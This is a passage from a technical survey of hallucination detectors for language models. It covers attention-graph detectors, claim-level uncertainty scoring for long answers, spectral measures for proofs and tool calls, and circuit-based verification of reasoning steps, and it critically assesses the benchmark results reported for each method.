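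Suppose training produced a message function that squares the attention weight. With one head, token 4 would receive an average of (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.01)/3 = 0.17 in $A_1$ and 0.11 in $A_2$. So a single round can detect whether attention is concentrated. After a second round, token 4 also has information about the tokens that token 3 attended to.

Each node starts with a list of the token's attention to itself in every head. A second version of CHARM adds the hidden state from one layer. To keep the graph small, CHARM sets every attention weight of 0.05 or less to zero and drops edges that have no weight left in any head. It also drops all edges between prompt tokens. After one to three rounds, a final network scores each answer token, or averages the tokens and scores the whole answer.

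### Earlier detectors as special cases

Frasca and colleagues prove that one round of message passing can reproduce Lookback Lens. The message function copies the attention weights into one set of slots if token $j$ is in the prompt and into another set if it is in the answer. The update function then computes the lookback ratio from the sums in the two sets and the token counts. AttentionScore is simpler to reproduce because it doesn't require the messages. The update function takes the logarithm of each self-attention weight, and the final steps average the results.

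Neural networks can only approximate division and logarithms, so the proofs show that the approximation error can be made as small as desired. The proof for Lookback Lens assumes a limit on text length and a graph without pruning, and the proof for AttentionScore assumes attention weights clipped away from zero. The experiments, however, prune the graph at 0.05, which removes most of the small weights that a long prompt receives. Even where the proofs apply, training might not produce a network that makes these approximations.

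LapEigvals is not a special case of CHARM because CHARM passes messages only from earlier tokens to later ones. A token's node therefore never aggregates the attention the token receives from later tokens, which is what the token's sink score measures.

### How much the edges add

The values in the table are AUROCs. The first two datasets have a label for each token and use Llama 2 7B Chat. The others, on film facts, pronouns and mathematics, have one label per answer and use Mistral 7B. As a control, Frasca and colleagues included fixed averaging, which takes the mean of either self-attention or attention weights over each token's neighbours and trains only a logistic regression. The table shows the better of these two versions.

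| Method | NQ | CNN/DM | Movies | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on layer 24 | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.777 |
| Lookback Lens, tuned | 0.719 | 0.744 | – | – | – |
| LapEigvals | – | – | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
| Fixed averaging | 0.668 | 0.705 | 0.786 | 0.658 | 0.774 |
| CHARM, attention only | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.803 | 0.704 | 0.765 |
| CHARM with layer 24 | 0.722 | 0.709 | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.808 |

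A version of CHARM is best in every column, but which version is best varies. Including hidden states improves results on pronouns and mathematics but worsens them on the two tasks with a source text, so choosing between the versions with and without hidden states requires validation data.

To test whether the graph helps, Frasca and colleagues replaced message passing with layers that process each token separately. When both versions could use hidden states, this change lowered the AUROC from 0.754 to 0.708 on CNN/DM and from 0.817 to 0.806 on Math. The graph appears to help more with summaries than with mathematics.

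That overstates the value of the graph structure, because the version without a graph also loses every attention weight between different tokens. Lookback Lens uses those weights without message passing and reaches 0.744 on CNN/DM. Compared with Lookback Lens, learning on the graph adds about 0.01 on that dataset and 0.03 on NQ. On Math, fixed averaging even beats the attention-only CHARM. A cleaner test would give each token a summary of its own attention weights and remove only message passing between tokens.

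Pruning edges hardly affects accuracy. On NQ, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.401 with about 198,000 edges per graph and 0.403 with 15,000, while memory fell from 1,177 to 104 megabytes. With 1,100 edges, the area was 0.384, above the probe's 0.362. The useful information therefore seems to be in a few strong links, which TOHA's tree also measures.

CHARM adds about a millisecond per answer once the attention maps are available. Semantic entropy took 5.9 seconds per question on Movies and had an AUROC of 0.70.

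### Transfer to new datasets and models

CHARM loses much of its advantage on unfamiliar data. When trained on NQ and tested on CNN/DM, it had an AUROC of 0.641, compared with 0.686 for Lookback Lens. When trained on CNN/DM and tested on NQ, it had 0.655, compared with 0.620 for Lookback Lens. Both detectors do far better on the task they were trained on, so both still need labels from the intended application.

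Transferring a detector to a new language model is harder still, because a head in one model has no particular relation to the head with the same number in another. To apply a detector trained on Llama 2 7B to the 13B version, Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the lookback ratios of the 7B model's heads from those of the 13B model's. The detector had an AUROC of 0.806 on the 13B model's answers to questions, compared with 0.933 for a detector trained on the 13B model itself.

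*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026), from the group that developed CHARM, measures the mismatch between attention heads in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For one hallucinated token, the lookback ratios at matching positions in the two models had a correlation of only 0.04. The paper's detector, also called LEMON, is a graph neural network whose output does not depend on the order of the heads within each layer. It also uses token probabilities and produces a score as each token appears.

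LEMON trains on labeled answers from several models, then scores a new model's answers without any labels from that model. Across 16 models and six datasets covering hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content), it beat the strongest baseline by up to 14 points of AUROC and added less than 8% overhead to generation. Matching the attention heads first and then training an ordinary classifier worked less well.

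## Checking long answers with graphs of claims and facts

A single score works for a short answer such as "Paris", but a biography of several paragraphs usually mixes right and wrong statements. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) split model-written texts into claims, about 25 per text. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were right. If errors occurred independently, only about one 25-claim biography in 3,700 would have no errors. A detector that flagged every biography would almost always be right, but it wouldn't show readers which parts to distrust.

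Comparing whole answers also works badly because long texts about the same person look alike even when their details conflict. *Luq* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the correlation between uncertainty scores and the share of correct claims in biographies, which is strongly negative for a good score. For GPT-3.5, the correlation was only −0.30 for the eigenvalue sum of Lin and colleagues, compared with −0.71 for a method that checks one sentence at a time.

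### Scoring each claim

Most black-box methods for long answers follow the same steps.

1. An LLM splits the answer into claims, the smallest statements that make sense on their own.
2. The model writes five to ten more answers to the same prompt.
3. An NLI model or an LLM tests whether each of these samples supports each claim.
4. The score of a claim is the share of samples that support it, or the average probability of entailment. A low value suggests an error.

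SelfCheckGPT does much the same with whole sentences, but a sentence with four correct claims and one wrong one is hard to score. Bouchard and colleagues tested biographies, for which average entailment had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.79 for claims and 0.65 to 0.72 for sentences. Using more than five samples raised the AUROC by less than 0.01. The entity probes of Obeso and colleagues also locate errors within a text, but they require access to hidden states.

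Claim scores can also help repair an answer. Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies from 72% to about 90%. An LLM can then write the remaining claims up as a new text. Bouchard and colleagues warn that readers may trust the new text too much, because some errors remain and readers no longer see which claims were doubtful.

### A graph of answers and claims

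*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) also splits the sampled answers into claims. An LLM merges all the claims into one list without duplicates. The graph has a node for each answer and each claim, and an edge wherever an answer supports a claim. Edges only join answers to claims, so the graph is bipartite.

In this graph, the number of answers that support a claim is its degree. Jiang and colleagues tested whether other measures of a node's importance, called centrality scores, work better. The most successful was closeness, which is high when a claim is few steps away from all the other nodes. For a connected graph with $|V|$ nodes,

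$$C(v) = \frac{|V|-1}{\sum_{u} d(v,u)},$$

where $d(v,u)$ is the number of edges on the shortest path from $v$ to $u$.

Suppose a model writes three answers, A, B and C, about the 1900 Olympics, and together they contain four claims. Only the last claim is false. The graph has seven nodes and seven edges.

| Claim | Supported by | Share of answers | Closeness | Laplacian centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
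| The Games took place in Paris | A, B, C | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| They were part of a World's Fair | A, B | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Women competed for the first time | A | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| The Games lasted two weeks | C | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The last two claims appear in the same share of answers, but they differ in closeness. The claim about women is two steps from the claim about the World's Fair, because answer A contains both, while "two weeks" is four steps away. A claim therefore scores higher on closeness when it appears in the same answer as well-supported claims. Here this ranks the true claim above the false one, but the ranking would have been wrong if A had contained the false claim and C the true one.

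Bouchard and colleagues added Laplacian centrality, which is the proportional fall in the sum of the squared Laplacian eigenvalues when a node is removed. The eigenvalues are not needed to compute it. The sum of their squares equals $\sum_i (d_i^2 + d_i)$, where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, so removing claim $v$ lowers it by

$$d_v^2 + d_v + 2\sum_{u \sim v} d_u ,$$

where the last sum runs over the answers that support the claim. For "two weeks", this is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 out of a total of 46. The score depends only on how many answers support the claim and how many claims those answers support, so it favors claims from long answers.

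Closeness needs a correction if the graph is in separate pieces. Jiang and colleagues' printed formula multiplies by the number of nodes in the graph and divides by the number in the claim's own piece, which would raise the scores of claims in small pieces. Their code uses the NetworkX library, whose correction lowers those scores instead.

### Whether the graph helps

Jiang and colleagues had three models write about 100 people from FActScore and 100 subjects from PopQA, which produced over 2,000 claims per setting on average. GPT-4-Turbo labeled each claim by comparing it with the subject's Wikipedia page. The AUROCs below are for FActScore with ten answers per subject.

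| Score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.748 | 0.701 | 0.675 |
| Share of answers | 0.852 | 0.839 | 0.829 |
| Share plus stated confidence | 0.879 | 0.838 | 0.833 |
| PageRank | 0.853 | 0.801 | 0.764 |
| Closeness | 0.898 | 0.855 | 0.867 |

Closeness scored 0.02 to 0.03 higher than the share of answers on PopQA, but the two were almost equal on Natural Questions, where the automatic labels were less reliable.

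The later study by Bouchard and colleagues found hardly any benefit from using the graph. It covered five newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and added 400 questions on science and geography to the biographies. In all ten combinations of model and dataset, average entailment came within 0.01 of the best graph score and sometimes beat it. The comparison slightly favored the graph, because it used whichever of five centrality scores did best.

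Ties may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. With ten answers, the share of answers that support a claim can take only ten values, so many claims tie, and closeness separates them. Average entailment is a continuous score and rarely ties. But ties cannot explain all of it, since Jiang and colleagues also used stated confidence to break ties, and closeness still did better.

The graph also needs more computation, so average entailment is the better default. With ten samples and 25 claims, average entailment takes 250 support tests and 11 LLM calls, including the calls that write the samples. The graph takes about 750 tests and 31 calls, because building it requires splitting every sample into claims and merging them.

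### LUQ

LUQ averages support without building a graph. It splits each of $n+1$ sampled answers into sentences and computes how well the other answers support them. For an answer $r$ with $|r|$ sentences,

$$C(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r' \ne r}\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{s \in r}\frac{e^{z_e}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}},$$

where $z_e$ and $z_c$ are the NLI model's raw scores for whether $r'$ entails or contradicts sentence $s$. The uncertainty about the question is the average of $1 - C(r)$ over all the answers. A variant called LUQ-Atomic uses claims instead of sentences.

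If support counts as 1 and its absence as 0, LUQ-Atomic gives answers A and C in the Olympics example a confidence of 0.5 and B a confidence of 0.75. B scores highest because it contains only the two best-supported claims. The uncertainty about the question is 0.42. This number can help decide whether to show any answer, but it does not locate the error.

Zhang and colleagues tested LUQ on biographies from six models. LUQ's correlation with factuality ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, compared with −0.30 to −0.73 for the eigenvalue sum. SelfCheckGPT's NLI version came close to LUQ, ranging from −0.53 to −0.85, so most of the gain comes from checking sentences separately. LUQ-Atomic did better than the sentence version.

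The fraction in LUQ's formula leaves out the NLI model's "neutral" option, so a claim can get a high score from a sample that never mentions it. If the probabilities are 0.02 for entailment, 0.01 for contradiction and 0.97 for neutral, the fraction is 0.67 even though the sample offers no support. Using the entailment probability alone would give 0.02, and Bouchard and colleagues found that this worked better for claims in all ten of their comparisons. They also tried scoring a whole answer by its lowest claim score, but the correlation with factuality was on average 0.10 to 0.17 weaker than when they used the mean.

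### Graphs of facts

A text can also be divided into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). A set of triples forms a knowledge graph, with people and things as nodes and relations as edges. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski et al., 2025) compares such graphs across sampled answers.

An LLM first lists the entities in the main answer, then the relations between them, and then the triples in each sentence. For the samples, it has to use the same entities and relations. Without this restriction, one graph might contain "member of" and another "plays in", and an exact comparison would miss the match. The simplest score for a fact $f$ is the share of samples whose graph lacks it:

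$$H(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of sample graphs that contain } f}{\text{number of samples}}.$$

Two variants replace exact matching with an LLM. In one, the LLM judges whether the sample's graph supports the fact, and in the other, whether the sample's text does. A sentence's score is the mean or maximum of its facts' scores.

Sawczyn and colleagues tested their method on the GPT-3 biographies from the SelfCheckGPT study and on a new set of answers to questions from several fields, both with sentences labeled by humans. To test it on single facts, they used GPT-4o to label 5,488 triples from the biographies by comparing them with Wikipedia. They report that the method finds false sentences about as well as the leading methods that use samples, but has a larger advantage when an LLM has to correct the text. Giving the LLM a list of wrong facts increased the factual content by 35.5% over a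 baseline, compared with 10.6% for a list of wrong sentences from SelfCheckGPT.

A triple has no place for details such as dates. Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics in 1903 and one in chemistry in 1911, and both facts become the triple (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize). Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs*, add qualifiers such as the year and field to each fact. The method matches facts across samples if they have the same subject, a similar relation and at least one type of qualifier in common. It then compares their objects and qualifier values. An LLM separately checks facts that have no match.

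Li and colleagues also built a benchmark of articles about 300 entities, with an average length of 644 tokens and five extra samples each. Three annotators labeled every sentence, with substantial agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect). Li and colleagues report that their method beats earlier ones on this benchmark and on others. One of these is GCA (from *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling*), which also compares triples across samples. Sawczyn and colleagues excluded GCA from their comparison because its developers had tuned six settings on the evaluation data.

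GraphEval (Sansford et al., 2024) turns the output into triples and tests them against the text in the prompt, so it needs no samples. It suits summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, and it can catch an error that the model would repeat in every sample, but not a mistake in the source text. *Lie to Me* (2025) describes a method in which the model checks its own answer in the form of a knowledge graph, without samples or a source text. This reportedly makes the model better at finding its own errors.

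### How splitting and extraction errors affect the scores

If the LLM misses a claim in the main answer, that claim gets no score or label. The AUROC does not measure such omissions, because it covers only the claims on the list.

Missed facts in the samples make true statements look doubtful. Suppose a share $s$ of the samples contain a fact, and extraction finds it in each of them with probability $q$. If extraction also reports the fact in a sample that lacks it with probability $f$, the measured share averages

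$$qs + f(1-s).$$

With $q = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, a fact in every sample gets an average error score of 0.20 instead of 0, and a fact in no sample gets 0.95 instead of 1. The harm is greatest when $q$ differs between facts, because a true fact in a complicated sentence can then score worse than a false one in a simple sentence. Sawczyn and colleagues observed that LLMs miss some entities and relations on the first pass, and that adding those that appeared in later steps improved the results.

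In a graph of answers and claims, a mistake about one claim can change the scores of others. Suppose the LLM wrongly marks answer C as supporting the World's Fair claim. The closeness of the "two weeks" claim then rises from 0.35 to 0.40, the same as that of the true claim about women, even though the share of answers that support "two weeks" stays at 0.33.

Bouchard and colleagues checked by hand how Gemini 2.5 Flash split 15 texts into 410 claims. One claim misrepresented the text, 13 needed context to make sense, and three were missing. These results are reassuring, but the sample is small and covers only one splitter, and the check did not measure how the errors affect AUROC.

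Very small claims can be hard to check even when the text is split accurately. Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to long texts by turning each statement into a question and sampling answers to it. When Bouchard and colleagues applied this approach to single claims in biographies, the best AUROCs were only 0.62 to 0.65, because a question about a small claim can have several right answers. For example, the natural question for "Katherine Ryan was an actor" is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. Farquhar and colleagues had used larger statements that each contained several claims, and got better results.

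Answers can also be too brief to compare, so Da and colleagues rewrite vague answers first. A model asked how many students became heroes might list three names in one answer and write "Three students became heroes" in another. The two answers are compatible, but their measured similarity is close to zero. Rewriting can make such answers agree more, but some of that agreement may come from the LLM that does the rewriting.

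### Graphs that link different outputs

Two other detectors avoid splitting texts into claims, but they need training examples. *Leveraging Graph Structures to Detect Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Nonkes, Agaronian and colleagues, 2024) links outputs from many questions in one graph. Each node is the embedding of a statement, and an edge joins two nodes whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.85. A graph attention network, a message-passing network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, then predicts the label of a new statement. The method relies on the assumption that false statements resemble one another even when their subjects differ.

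For training data, Llama 2 13B wrote true and misleading statements about 2,000 biomedical questions, as if for a multiple-choice exam. Each question had three true statements, including an added reference answer, and eight false ones. False statements shared one label, and each of the three kinds of true statement had its own. The graph network's average recall over the four labels was 0.51 on the test set, compared with 0.37 for a similar network without the graph and 0.25 for guessing.

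This result probably overstates the value of the graph. Nonkes and colleagues assigned statements to the training and test sets at random, so statements about the same question could appear in both, and the graph links similar statements. The graph is also very dense, with 26 million edges that give each statement about 2,400 neighbours on average, over a tenth of the dataset.

The method, with a newly trained network, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 78.0 for false sentences in the GPT-3 biographies from the SelfCheckGPT study. Chance is 73.0, and a SelfCheckGPT variant that compares embeddings reached 82.0. The method is also hard to use in real time because it must compare each new statement with all the stored ones.

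*SiGHT* (Chen, Chiang and Peng, 2026) instead turns each text into a graph of its words, so it can check a new text without comparing it with stored ones. An LLM writes false versions of material from a domain's structured knowledge, and a graph attention network learns to tell them from the originals without human labels. The network has only 30,000 parameters and takes 0.34 seconds per text.

On question-answering data from MS MARCO and RAGTruth, *SiGHT*'s F1 score was 46.94% higher than that of earlier graph methods. An earlier version of the abstract reported a gain of 37.31%. These gains are relative, so they are hard to interpret without the baseline's score. A 46.94% gain could mean a rise from 0.40 to 0.59 or from 0.60 to 0.88. A network trained on deliberately written errors may also learn their style and miss the mistakes that a language model makes unprompted.

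## Checking reasoning steps and tool calls

A detector can judge the claims in a biography one by one, but the steps of a calculation or proof depend on one another, so an early mistake can invalidate every later step. In a tool call, where a model sends a request to another program, a mistake can also cause harm before anyone reads the request.

### What counts as an error

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B evaluate $7\times((5+9)+7)$, which equals 147. The model added 5 and 9 to get 14, then wrote 7 × 14 = 98 and 98 + 7 = 105. The second step's arithmetic is right, but the step is wrong because it multiplies before adding the 7 inside the brackets. The third step is harder to label because it follows correctly from the mistaken 98. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by discarding every step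 after the first wrong one.

A wrong step can also lead to a right answer. If a model takes "True and False" to be True, it still evaluates "True or (True and False)" correctly. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, also found that some models chose the right option in a multiple-choice test through a process of elimination that was close to guessing.

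Reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer, often correct themselves. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,260 traces with 247,700 steps in total. The models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and the whole answer about 6 times. Most of their wrong steps did not contribute to the final answer. A detector may therefore be good at finding wrong steps but not wrong answers, or the reverse.

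A program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, but it rejects sound proofs when a library is missing or time runs out. A tool call is a request, written by the model, for another program to do something such as book an appointment. A correctly formatted call can still name a function that doesn't exist or contain a wrong value.

### Valid and invalid proofs

*Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) tests whether the graph signal measures can tell valid proofs from invalid ones. A model reads the proof once, and the detector compares one measure at one layer with a threshold. The candidate measures include the Fiedler value, the high-frequency energy ratio, spectral entropy, and smoothness, which is 1 minus the ratio of the Dirichlet energy to its maximum.

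The data are 454 Lean proofs for competition problems from the MiniF2F benchmark. People wrote the 154 valid proofs, and language models wrote the 300 that Lean rejected. Seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families, processed all 454 proofs. The reported accuracy depends heavily on how Noël chose the settings.

| How the settings were chosen | Accuracy across the seven models |
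|---|---|
| Measure, layer and threshold tuned on all the proofs | 85.9–95.6% |
| All three chosen on inner folds, tested on outer folds | 82.8–85.9% |
| Threshold set on one fifth of the proofs, tested on another fifth | 73.6–83.5% |
| Always answering "invalid" | about 57% |

The first row overstates the performance a user would get, because the same proofs were used for tuning and testing. Five measures and 32 layers give 160 combinations to choose from, and some will fit the sample by chance. The second row avoids this problem. In the third row, every model did worse on the test proofs than on the proofs used to set its threshold, but with only 91 test proofs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

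The labels are a bigger problem. When the detector accepted a proof that Lean had rejected, Noël reviewed the proof and often changed its label to valid. These changes affected 33 to 51 proofs per model. The number of valid proofs now ranges from 187 to 205 depending on which model processed them, although a proof's validity cannot depend on that. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best accuracy of 94.1% means about 427 correct decisions, 39 of which involve changed labels. With Lean's original labels, the same threshold would score about 85%. Two raters audited 51 of the relabeled proofs and found that about 14% were incomplete and contained text acknowledging failure. Noël marks the headline results as using the corrected labels but does not say which labels the held-out tests use, so relabeling may also explain part of the gap between the rows.

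Authorship is a further confound, because with the original labels a detector that only recognised human writing would have been right every time. The first of Noël's two controls compared 16 relabelled model-written proofs with 16 wrong ones, and only the Fiedler value separated them significantly. This is weak evidence, because the detector was used to help select the 16 "valid" proofs.

In the second, better control, Noël corrupted 40 human proofs by deleting steps or inserting wrong lemmas. This raised the average high-frequency ratio in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B from 0.331 to 0.378. The invalid proofs in the main data averaged 0.450 at that layer, so corrupting the logic produced only about 40% of the gap between the original human proofs and the invalid ones. The rest could come from models rather than humans having written the invalid proofs, or from the models' errors being worse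 than the ones Noël introduced.

The signal is also much weaker outside short formal proofs. Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by their typical spread, fell from 6.69 for one-line proofs to 1.31 for proofs with seven or more steps. It was 0.78 for 227 informal solutions to MATH problems. The detector classified 77.1% of these solutions correctly, while always giving the more common label would have scored 76.6%. On a balanced subset of 106 solutions, its accuracy was 68.4%.

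Results were more encouraging in a search for new proofs. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and one was selected. Selecting at random succeeded on 22.4% of problems, by log probability on 29.8%, by the high-frequency ratio on 34.2%, and by both measures combined on 37.1%. Log probability had a higher AUROC than the high-frequency ratio, though (0.979 compared with 0.962). The spectral measure seems most useful as an addition to token probabilities.

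### Wrong tool calls

*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* applies the same measures to tool calls from the Glaive function-calling dataset. Three models wrote 1,000 calls each at temperature 0.3, and 20% to 22% of the calls were wrong. The detector sits between the model and the tool, so it can stop a call before the tool runs.

The paper favors high recall, the share of wrong calls that the detector flags. This lowers precision, the share of flagged calls that are wrong. The number of calls someone would have to review is the number of errors caught divided by the precision.

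| Detector | Errors caught | Precision | Calls flagged out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, flag everything | 207 of 207 | 20.7% | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B, one feature | 196 of 207 | 22.0% | 891 |
| Mistral 7B, five features for recall | 189 of 207 | 38.3% | 493 |
| Mistral 7B, five features for AUROC | 170 of 207 | 60.5% | 281 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one feature | 213 of 217 | 23.6% | 903 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five features for recall | 212 of 217 | 34.0% | 624 |

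The single feature for Mistral flags 891 calls, including 695 of the 793 correct ones. It catches 196 errors, only about 12 more than flagging 891 calls at random would. The Llama feature has an AUROC of 0.541, close to chance. These results don't support the paper's description of the single features as "near-perfect hallucination detectors". They also don't support its claim that attention turns into noise when a model makes an error, since most correct calls cross the threshold too.

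The five-feature detectors are more useful. The best one for Mistral has an AUROC of 0.900 and flags fewer than a third of the calls. However, its five features are chosen from 128 (four measures at each of 32 layers), which allows about 265 million possible sets, so the selection could easily overfit. The paper recommends calibrating on 50 to 100 labeled calls, which would contain only 10 to 20 errors at these error rates. It describes calibration on held-out data, but its counts cover every error in the 1,000 calls, and it reports no nested test like the one for proofs.

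Llama's results on financial requests look better, with 86.1% recall at 81.0% precision, but 61.3% of those calls were wrong. The detector also flagged about 32% of the correct calls. If only 21.7% of calls were wrong, as in the general set, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 43%.

For Mistral, perplexity did nearly as well as the best single spectral measure, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.804. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, its AUROC was 0.28, which the paper treats as useless. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.72, still below the 0.812 for smoothness.

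A high value of a spectral measure can also indicate an error in one setting and a correct output in another. High spectral entropy marks errors in tool calls, whereas Noël associates it with valid proofs. Within Llama-3.2-3B, valid proofs had lower entropy than invalid ones at layer 25 (1.82 versus 2.45) but higher entropy at layer 27 (3.03 versus 2.44). These detectors therefore also need labeled examples to set the layer, the threshold and whether high or low values count as errors. A threshold set for one model doesn't work for others either. When Noël applied the threshold for Llama-3.1-8B to three other models processing the proofs, accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%.

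### Tracing the computation behind a step

An attention graph shows where information moves but not what the model does with it. Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes one token at a time and does much of the computation. Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), from Zhao and colleagues, includes both attention and the feed-forward networks in its graph.

1. Replace each feed-forward network with a transcoder, a network trained to give nearly the same output using a small number of active features. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active for any token. Some have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication.
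2. At the last token of a reasoning step, trace backwards from the model's most likely next tokens to the features and input tokens that contributed to them. This produces an attribution graph, with weighted edges that show how much each node influenced another.
3. Keep the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence, and summarise the graph in a list of numbers. These include the number of active features in each layer, the strength of their activation, the density of the graph and the shortest path from input to output.
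4. Train a classifier made of many small decision trees to label the step right or wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on Llama 3.1 8B with Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. A program and a Llama 3.3 70B judge had to agree on each label for the first two sets, while the judge alone labeled GSM8K. The table shows AUROCs for the classifier trained on one set and tested on another.

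| Training data | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best score from token outputs, untrained | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

CRV beats the baselines when it is trained on the same task it is tested on, but it transfers poorly. A classifier trained on GSM8K does no better than chance on Boolean expressions, and one trained on Boolean expressions does worse than chance on GSM8K. Training on all three datasets together mostly solves this, but only for tasks in the training data.

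Errors were rare, at 0.2% of Boolean steps, 1.2% of arithmetic steps and 6.6% of GSM8K steps, so even a high AUROC leaves many false alarms. To catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, CRV has to flag 37% of the correct steps, so only about 3 in 100 flagged steps are errors. On GSM8K, catching 95% of the errors requires flagging 80% of the correct steps.

The comparison with hidden-state probes is less convincing. Zhao and colleagues' probes scored 0.53 to 0.56, far below the 0.92 that Orgad and colleagues reported for mathematics with a probe on the exact answer. Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the whole step, and on two of the three datasets their best layer was the token embeddings, which precede all of the model's computation. A probe on a better-chosen token might close much of the gap.

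The shape of the graph also contributes little. On arithmetic, removing measures of paths, density and central nodes lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing the statistics on node influence and activation lowered it to 0.883. Most of the signal therefore comes from which features are active and how strongly.

CRV's main advantage is that it can help explain an error. In the bracket example, the graph pointed to an active multiplication feature in the last layer. When Zhao and colleagues set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 first and reached 147. In a second case, they corrected an error by strengthening a multiplication feature. These examples show that such repairs are possible, but two cases are too few to tell how often they work.

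CRV requires too much computation for routine use. Training the transcoders took 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs, and every reasoning step needs its own attribution graph. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a research tool rather than a practical verifier.

### Graphs of reasoning steps

Another kind of graph takes less computation to build and uses only the text of the trace. Its nodes are the reasoning steps, and an edge means that one step depends on another. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats such a graph as part of the output, not as a representation of the model's hidden reasoning. Lee and colleagues support this caution with their finding that the dependencies visible in the text did not match the causal influence of one step on another inside the model.

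Banfi and colleagues tested whether the structure of a reasoning trace, without its text, can predict whether the final answer is right. They used Llama-3.1-8B to label whether and how each pair of steps was connected, then gave a graph neural network only these connections. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the network's predictions were 64.8% to 70.5% accurate for three models, compared with 57.6% to 65.9% for predictions based on trace length alone.

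When classifying individual steps, a similar network recognised 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of those containing an error such as a false claim or a miscalculation. Banfi and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on a step's relation to other steps, whereas an error usually lies in the step's content. For example, a step containing 7 × 8 = 54 can have the same connections as one containing 7 × 8 = 56.

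*LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) gives each node an embedding of its text and uses an NLI model to add edges that mark entailment or contradiction. The training and test data were 8,000 traces, half with correct final answers. Average accuracy was 77%, compared with 66–67% for length alone and 74–75% for an earlier method that arranges steps in a tree. Accuracy fell to 53–55% when structural information replaced the embeddings. The comparisons did not include a classifier that uses the embeddings without edges, so the graph's contribution is unknown.

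The embeddings may also have helped the network recognise questions it had seen in training. Jaulmes and Alam took 2,000 traces from each of four benchmarks. GPQA and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench have fewer than 1,000 problems each, so many problems must appear several times, and the paper does not mention keeping all traces of one problem on the same side of the train-test split. The method beat the tree on these two benchmarks by 6 to 11 points, but did worse than the tree on MATH and MMLU-Pro, which have over 12,000 problems each. Jaulmes and Alam instead attribute the difference to the NLI model's poor handling of mathematics.

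Both methods are hard to apply to long traces because of the work they require. Banfi and colleagues' annotator must judge 4,950 pairs of steps for a 100-step trace, and building one of Jaulmes and Alam's graphs takes up to three minutes on an older GPU.

Dependencies are still useful for interpreting flags from a detector that reads the steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that finds most wrong steps in long traces but also flags many correct ones. According to the paper, 44% of these false alarms come from error propagation, where the tool misjudges a few early steps and then flags later steps that build on them. A reviewer who sees many flags close together can save time by following the edges back to the earliest flagged step and checking it first.

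## Building a test set with sound labels

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. In one study, labeling the same answers with a different method lowered a detector's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.58, even though the detector's scores had not changed. Building a test set involves choosing questions, having the model answer them, labeling the answers, deciding what to do with refusals and splitting the data, and a mistake at any of these steps can distort the result.

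### Choosing the questions

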